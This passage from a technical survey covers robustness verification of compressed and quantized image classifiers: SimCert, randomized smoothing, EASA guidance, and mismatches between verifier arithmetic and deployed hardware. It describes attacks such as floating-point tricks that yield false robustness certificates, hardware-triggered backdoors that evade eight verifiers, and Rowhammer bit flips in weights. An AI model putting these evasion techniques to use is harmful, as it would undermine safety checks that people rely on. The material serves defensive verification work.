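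Their program compares a model with the version that a compiler has optimised to run faster. It draws random inputs near a given input and counts how often the two versions predict different classes. As it draws more, it updates a confidence interval for the probability of disagreement. It accepts the compiled version if the whole interval lies at or below a chosen threshold, and rejects it if the whole interval lies clearly above. If neither happens within a maximum number of draws, the result is inconclusive.

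Checking ordinary confidence intervals repeatedly makes a wrong verdict more likely, so the program uses wider intervals that keep the total error rate within a set limit. With a threshold of 0.1%, it accepted 817 of 840 cases, rejected 4 and left 19 inconclusive. Subject to the method's small permitted error rate, between 97.3% and 99.5% of the cases meet the threshold.

The same kind of test works for robustness if the program counts how often the class differs from that of the original image. But the result doesn't rule out an attack. In the previous section's ten-pixel model, about 30 million of the 25¹⁰ combinations at radius 12 are counterexamples, or 3 in 10 million. A million random draws would have a 73% chance of missing all of them. At radius 10, only one of 17 trillion combinations is a counterexample, so random draws would almost certainly miss it, while a gradient attack would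 find it directly.

In *SimCert*, Li, Song and Li (2026) calculate, without sampling, a guarantee that the outputs of the original and compressed networks differ by at most a tolerance τ on a chosen share of the inputs, such as 99.99%. They call this share the confidence level, although it is not the probability that the result is correct.

SimCert passes bounds through both networks together and tracks the difference between them. Suppose a layer of the original network receives x, and the compressed network's input to that layer is smaller by d. Before the activation function, the outputs of the two layers differ by

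(W − W′)x + W′d + (b − b′),

where W and b are the original weights and biases and W′ and b′ the compressed ones. The weights barely change in a mild compression, so the first term is small. If SimCert bounded the two networks separately, it would lose this advantage. At the end, it has two linear functions of the input that enclose the difference between the outputs.

It then treats the input as random and limits the probability that the linear functions exceed the tolerance. An earlier method used Hoeffding's inequality, which only considers how far a value can range. SimCert uses Bernstein's inequality, which also considers the variance. For a quantity with variance σ² that never strays more than M from its mean, the probability of exceeding the mean by t or more is at most

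exp(−t² / (2σ² + 2Mt/3)).

Bernstein's inequality gives a better guarantee than Hoeffding's when most values lie close to the mean. In the paper's example, x is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the difference lies between 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40, and the tolerance is 0.5. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that at least 13.9% of inputs stay within the tolerance, and Bernstein's guarantees at least 23.6%. Both figures are very cautious, since calculating directly from the two functions shows that at least 77.8% of inputs do. The upper function never exceeds 0.43, and the lower one falls below −0.5 only when x is less than −5/9. This direct calculation is much harder with thousands of pixels, so such methods rely on general inequalities.

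In the CIFAR-10 tests, allowing exceptions on 0.01% of the inputs increased the certified radius by only 9% to 20% compared with a method that allows none. These tests changed only 30 pixels per image and used networks with some neurons pruned, rather than quantized networks. SimCert's formulas for quantized networks cover changed weights but not the rounding of activations after each layer, so they don't fully describe an integer network.

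Two similar networks can both be easy to attack, so to infer robustness from similarity, the user also needs a proof that the original network is robust. If the original network's winning class leads by at least m throughout the box and compression changes no score by more than τ, the same class leads by at least m − 2τ in the compressed network. With SimCert, the bound on score changes may fail on 0.01% of the box, and an attacker would look for those inputs.

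Randomized smoothing guards against attackers by classifying many noisy copies of an image and taking a vote. If one class wins by a large enough majority, a theorem shows that no change within a certain radius can alter the result of an ideal vote over infinitely many copies. The uncertainty comes from estimating the majority with a limited number of copies. Lechner and colleagues mention IntRS, a 2021 version for quantized networks, but note that it only covers changes measured by the L₂ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 4 gives an L₂ norm of 4 · 28 = 112, so IntRS would need a radius of 112 to cover the whole box at ε = 4. Because the guarantee applies to the vote and not to a single run of the network, the deployed system has to classify many copies of every image.

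### What official guidance says

A certified input is an image at which a verifier has proved one network robust. In aviation, certification means that an authority has approved a product. A certified robust accuracy of 95.6% does not mean that an authority has approved the network, and such approval would not imply a proof for every input.

The second issue of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper on machine learning covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. EASA asks developers to show that a trained model stays stable under disturbances such as sensor noise, across all the conditions they designed it for. It also asks them to test the model in adverse conditions, using rare cases, inputs unlike the training data and adversarial examples.

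The paper calls formal methods a promising way to provide the robustness evidence, but notes that they appear to be "limited to local evaluations". Proofs in this field are local in that each covers a small box around one image. Snow or fog changes many pixels by far more than four steps, so a proof at ε = 4 doesn't cover it. EASA also suggests using integer programming to find adversarial examples and adding them to the training data. This works even if the solver leaves other inputs undecided.

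The guidance is more demanding about changes after training. It lists the choice of a fixed-point format as an allowable optimisation if it doesn't affect the model's behaviour or performance. Otherwise, the change has to go back through the learning process and its verification. Developers should also show that the conversion has preserved the model's required properties, which EASA expects to require specific methods, such as formal ones. They then have to recheck the converted model's stability and robustness. For a quantized network, this supports verifying the integer version directly. These objectives include no minimum share of proved inputs and no rule for counting undecided ones, so the developer would have to justify both.

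EASA says that the concept paper is not definitive guidance and that following it doesn't guarantee approval. EASA is still developing formal rules. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply this general framework to the rules for each area of aviation.

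The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, describes how to select, apply and manage formal methods when proving robustness properties of neural networks. It is a methodology, so following it doesn't make a network robust or mean that the network is approved for use.

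## Whether a verdict holds on the deployed hardware

EASA has good reason to ask developers to recheck a model after converting it for its target hardware, because a complete verifier's result applies only to the arithmetic it models. If the chip rounds, adds or scales numbers differently, it runs a different network, and an attack may succeed on an image that the verifier reported as "robust". The completeness proof doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the chip and the verifier use the same arithmetic.

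### How the arithmetic can differ

These small calculations show how each kind of mismatch changes a result:

| Source of the mismatch | Verifier | Chip |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding mode | 5/2 rounded down: 2 | 5/2 rounded to nearest, halves up: 3 |
| Accumulator width | 30,000 + 10,000 in 32 bits: 40,000 | The same sum in 16 bits: −25,536 |
| Scale factor | 600 · 1/3 = 200 | 600 · 85/256, rounded: 199 |
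| Fused layers | ⌊3/2⌋ + ⌊3/2⌋ = 2 | ⌊(3 + 3)/2⌋ = 3 |
| Layer left in floating point | 2 · ⌊5/2⌋ = 4 | 2 · 5/2 = 5 |

The accumulator is the register that holds the running sum. With unsigned 8-bit inputs and signed 8-bit weights, each product is at most 255 · 128 = 32,640 in magnitude. Ignoring the bias, a signed 32-bit accumulator can add 65,793 such products without overflowing, but a 16-bit one can overflow on the second. Some chips then wrap around to negative numbers, as in the table. Interval bounds fail on these chips because a larger sum can produce a smaller output. Other chips saturate, stopping at the largest value the register can hold. The verifier has to show that neither happens, by bounding the final sum if the chip wraps around and every partial sum if it saturates.

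If the scale factor M is not a power of two, an integer-only chip may have to store an approximation of it, such as 85/256 for 1/3. Real chips use more digits, which makes differences rarer than in the table. The verifier should still use the stored fraction.

Compilers fuse neighbouring layers to avoid writing intermediate results to memory, which can remove a rounding step. Verifiers also merge layers. They typically combine ReLU neurons that are always active with the next layer, as Jia and Rinard (2020) point out in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. The merged weights don't appear in the deployed network.

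Even the tools for training quantized networks differ in where they round. According to NVIDIA's comparison, its toolkit for the TensorFlow framework rounds a layer's inputs and weights and uses symmetric scales, whose zero point is 0. TensorFlow's own toolkit rounds the outputs and weights and uses asymmetric scales. Both let the developer leave some layers unquantized.

A layer can also run in floating point because the chip's software doesn't support its number format. STMicroelectronics' *Deep Quantized Neural Network support* describes a code generator with optimised routines for 32-bit floats, signed 8-bit integers and single bits. For other formats, it falls back on 32-bit floats where possible and converts the numbers before or after the layer. A verifier that models a 4-bit layer with integers would then check the wrong computation. Taking the arithmetic from the compiled program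 is therefore safer than taking it from the training framework's file.

### Integers stored as 32-bit floats

A verifier that runs on a GPU may store its integers as 32-bit floating-point numbers, which can represent every integer exactly only up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216. Between 2²⁴ and 2²⁵ they can represent only even integers, between 2²⁵ and 2²⁶ only multiples of 4, and above 2²⁶ only multiples of 8. If every product has the maximum size of 32,640, a sum of 514 products stays within the 2²⁴ limit and a sum of 515 exceeds it.

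Most layers of the MNIST network of Lechner and colleagues have more inputs per neuron than that. Each neuron in the fifth convolutional layer, for example, has 3,456 inputs (3 × 3 positions in 384 channels).

| Layer | Inputs per neuron | Largest possible sum |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 25 | 0.8 million |
| Convolution 2 | 576 | 18.8 million |
| Convolution 3 | 1,152 | 37.6 million |
| Convolution 4 | 2,304 | 75.2 million |
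| Convolution 5 | 3,456 | 112.8 million, or about 2²⁶·⁷ |
| Fully connected 1 | 2,048, or 25,088 with padding | 66.8 or 818.9 million |
| Fully connected 2 | 128 | 4.2 million |

The following neuron would fit into the fifth convolutional layer. It adds three groups of products in this order:

1. 2,048 inputs of 128 with weight 64, which add up to exactly 2²⁴.
2. 64 inputs that may each be 0 or 1, with weight 1.
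3. 1,024 inputs of 128 with weight −128, which add up to −2²⁴.

The exact sum is the number of 1s in the second group. Dividing by 64 and rounding down gives 1 if all 64 inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. But in 32-bit floats, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴, so each added 1 is lost and the output is always 0.

Suppose class A always scores 1 and class B scores twice this neuron's output. On a chip with a 32-bit integer accumulator, setting all 64 inputs to 1 gives a counterexample, because B wins by 2 to 1. The verifier's interval for the sum should run from 0 to 64, with centre 32 and half-width 32. In floating point, the centre comes out as 0, so the interval runs from −32 to 32. After division, rounding and clipping, both ends are 0, and the verifier returns "robust" without splitting the box. Testing the counterexample directly would also miss the error, because the same arithmetic gives B a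 score of 0.

A GPU usually computes several partial sums in parallel, so it might get this neuron right and a different one wrong.

This worst case need not occur in a trained network. In the MNIST network's number format, the final sum is divided by 64, so any sum of 16,384 or more exceeds the 8-bit output range and is clipped, which removes the error. A wrong output therefore requires a partial sum that passes 2²⁴ and later falls back below 16,384.

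A user can check for this by adding up the absolute values of each neuron's weights and multiplying by 255. If the result plus the absolute value of the bias is below 2²⁴, ordinary sums are exact in any order. The limit for interval bounds is 2²³, because the interval centres can be half-integers. For a neuron with 3,456 inputs, the lower limit allows an average absolute weight of about 9.5 integer steps, or 0.15 in the network's format. Trained weights in such a wide layer are usually much smaller, so the layer would probably pass. The check doesn't cover methods such as Winograd convolution, which transform the numbers before multiplying them.

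Lechner and colleagues train with "fake quantization", which usually means keeping numbers in floating point and rounding them to the allowed values. They don't state in the paper which number format their verifier uses. Anyone relying on its verdicts should look up the format in the released code and run the check on the weights.

### False verdicts on floating-point networks

The best evidence that such mismatches matter comes from floating-point networks. Jia and Rinard attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier that uses an integer programming solver. They took images that the verifier had proved robust and darkened each one until the proof only just succeeded. They then asked the verifier for the allowed image closest to changing the class, and altered its pixels at random by up to 0.0000002 on a scale from 0 to 1. They tried this on five ways of computing convolutions in PyTorch, with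 32 images from each data set:

| Implementation | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

In total, they found counterexamples to the verifier's "robust" verdicts in 82 of 320 cases. They had moved each image to the edge of what the verifier could prove, so this is not an error rate for ordinary images. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the darkened ones. Its loose bounds left a margin larger than the rounding errors.

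That margin does not protect against an attacker who also supplies the weights. Jia and Rinard built a network that CROWN wrongly certified for all five implementations. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a certifier that multiplies the radius by a bound on how fast the network's scores can change. The certifier has a machine-checked correctness proof and calculates with exact fractions, but it assumes the network does too. On three normally trained networks, Murray found false certificates only at radii of about 0.000002 or less. A search among 8-bit images found none at the usual radii.

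Murray then added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and subtracted its effect again in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing. In 32-bit floats the large numbers cancel but their rounding errors remain, much as in the example with 2²⁴. Accuracy stayed at 98.3%, but 24 of the 9,549 certified test images now had counterexamples. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates on Fashion-MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10 (7.9% of its certified images).

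In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) gave an MNIST network hidden backdoors that are triggered by the computer running it instead of by the image. One contains the sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which is 0 in 32-bit floats and 1 in 64-bit floats. Depending on the result, the network works normally or misclassifies almost everything. Other backdoors are triggered by the order of addition. On the same GPU in PyTorch, a network with one of these classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in batches of ten, but 0.11% when it processed them one at a time.

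The backdoor that is hardest for verifiers to detect adds 512 ones and a huge number, then subtracts the huge number. Adding the ones first gives 512, while adding them after the huge number gives 0. None of the eight verifiers tested detected this backdoor or the one that depends on precision. Szász and colleagues didn't trigger the hardest backdoor in any of their eight test environments, but they argue that a verifier should cover every possible order of operations, since users rarely know which one their system uses.

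Verifying the program code itself would avoid the gap between model and implementation, but current tools aren't ready. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested eight general-purpose verifiers for C programs on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 tasks with known answers, ranging from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools solved 11% of the tasks correctly and gave wrong verdicts on 3%, so about a fifth of their verdicts were wrong.

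The collection also shows that floating point can break the monotonicity that interval bounds rely on. The activation function x / (1 + |x|) never decreases in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit floats its value falls from 0.9375 at 15 to 0.93749994 at 15.000003. For an 8-bit activation function, a developer can rule out such a decrease by checking all 256 inputs.

### What integer arithmetic solves

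Integer addition gives the same result in every order unless the register saturates. The backdoors that depend on the order of addition therefore stop working, and neither the batch size nor the number of threads affects the result. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a way to get verdicts that hold in practice.

Jia and Rinard show how a network can get the same benefit on floating-point hardware. If every activation is a multiple of s₀ and every weight is a multiple of s₁, the exact sum of their products is a multiple of s₀s₁. As long as the error stays below half of s₀s₁, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple removes the error. In the example with 2²⁴, s₀s₁ is 1 and the error reaches 64, so the method would fail.

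Even with integer arithmetic, a network's output depends on the rounding mode, the stored scale factors, how overflow is handled and which layers the compiler fuses. If any layer stays in floating point, the output also depends on the order in which operations run. But all of these are fixed properties of the compiled program, and a verifier can model them exactly if the manufacturer documents them.

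### Making the verdict hold

A GPU verifier can avoid rounding errors by computing its bounds in integers. To avoid halves, it can replace the centre and half-width with lⱼ + uⱼ and uⱼ − lⱼ, then divide by an extra 2 at the end. Again leaving out the bias, 32-bit accumulators can't overflow with up to 32,896 inputs, which is enough for every layer of the MNIST network. But lⱼ + uⱼ can reach 510, so it doesn't fit the 8-bit multiplication units that make integer networks fast. Using lⱼ and uⱼ directly keeps the numbers being multiplied within 8 bits but takes four matrix multiplications instead of two. Another option is 64-bit floats, which hold every integer up to 2⁵³, though many GPUs process them much more slowly.

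If a layer has to stay in floating point, the verifier can round outwards, moving lower limits down and upper limits up after every operation. In the example with 2²⁴, this would give an interval from −32 to 160, which contains the true range of 0 to 64 but is much wider. Such loose intervals can stop a verifier from certifying robustness. Murray tested GPUPoly, a GPU verifier that accounts for rounding in this way, and found that with 32-bit floats it certified almost nothing on four of five networks. Murray's own method bounds the rounding error separately and takes milliseconds per image on a CPU, but it covers changes measured by the L₂ norm and is not complete.

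Outward rounding also covers only the order of addition that the verifier uses. In the sum of 512 ones, adding the ones first involves no rounding, so the interval contains only 512, but another order produces 0.

Running the counterexample on the device shows whether a "vulnerable" verdict holds there. When Manino and colleagues translated networks from the verification competition into C, they dropped 2 of 208 tasks because none of the known counterexamples for those two still worked. A "robust" verdict has no counterexample to run, but the developer can run a few thousand images through both the chip and the verifier's model and compare the outputs of every layer. In an integer network they should match exactly, so a single difference proves that the verifier's model is wrong. Even if every output matches, the model could still be wrong on images that weren't tested.

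### Machine-checked proofs

A verifier that uses the right arithmetic may still contain a programming error. One safeguard is to have it output a proof that a smaller, formally verified program can check. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) built such a system for binarized networks. Their solver treats each neuron as a counting rule, as Jia and Rinard's does, and records every conclusion with the rules it follows from.

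For example, suppose a neuron outputs 1 whenever at least two of its statements are true. If the solver has established that the output is 0, it may record that two particular statements aren't both true. The checker only has to confirm that this conclusion follows from the neuron's rule, without searching for it. If the recorded steps end in a contradiction, no counterexample exists.

The system produced checked proofs for 99% of the test problems that had no counterexample, compared with 62% for the best earlier method. Solving and checking together were nine times faster than with earlier certified approaches, partly because the proofs use only one step per counting rule, which keeps them short. Checking also exposed a bug in Yang and colleagues' solver, which they then fixed.

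According to the same paper, no fully verified proof checker exists for the usual neural network verifiers. The GPU search with interval bounds would be a good candidate for one. Its proof could be the list of cuts. A checker would rebuild the final boxes from this list and bound each one in exact integer arithmetic. A search through two million boxes makes about a million cuts. At three bytes each, two for the pixel and one for the position, the list would take about 3 MB. Checking would need no attacks and only about half as many bound computations as the search.

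A checked proof still depends on the network description used as its input. Similarly, a proof assistant has checked the theory in Murray's work, but the certificates come from a separate Python program that has not been proved correct.

### When the weights change in memory

A robustness proof assumes that the chip uses the weights the verifier checked. An attacker may be able to change the stored weights without touching the input image. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses some rows of a memory chip so often that cells in neighbouring rows leak charge and their bits flip. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an 8-bit weight of 85. Flipping its sign bit turns it into −43, which can be enough to change the predicted class.

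Quantization limits the damage a bit flip can do, since a flip changes an 8-bit weight by at most 128 steps, whereas a flip in the exponent of a floating-point weight can make it far larger. But Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which flipping a single critical bit was enough, on average, to compromise a quantized network.

Verifying every altered network separately would take too long. A network with 50,000 8-bit parameters has 400,000 possible single-bit flips, so at 20 seconds per check, verifying one image could take 93 days. BFAVerifier, a program by Zhang and colleagues, instead replaces the weight with an interval that contains every value a flip could produce. For a weight of 85, these values are −43, 21, 69, 81, 84, 87, 93 and 117. The program can divide the interval to avoid covering large gaps, such as the one between −43 and 21. It then computes linear bounds on the network's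 outputs and uses an integer programming solver for any case the bounds can't prove, which makes it complete in theory.

The tests of BFAVerifier covered networks with 30 to 5,120 hidden neurons, weights of 4 to 8 bits and one to four flipped bits. BFAVerifier proved most of the networks safe from these bit-flip attacks. Computing bounds for all the flips of a weight together was up to 30 times faster than checking each flip separately.

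BFAVerifier assumes that only the weights and biases are quantized and that the chip converts them back and computes in floating point. Its proofs therefore don't apply to a chip that also rounds activations to integers. They also don't cover attackers who flip bits in the activations while the network runs.
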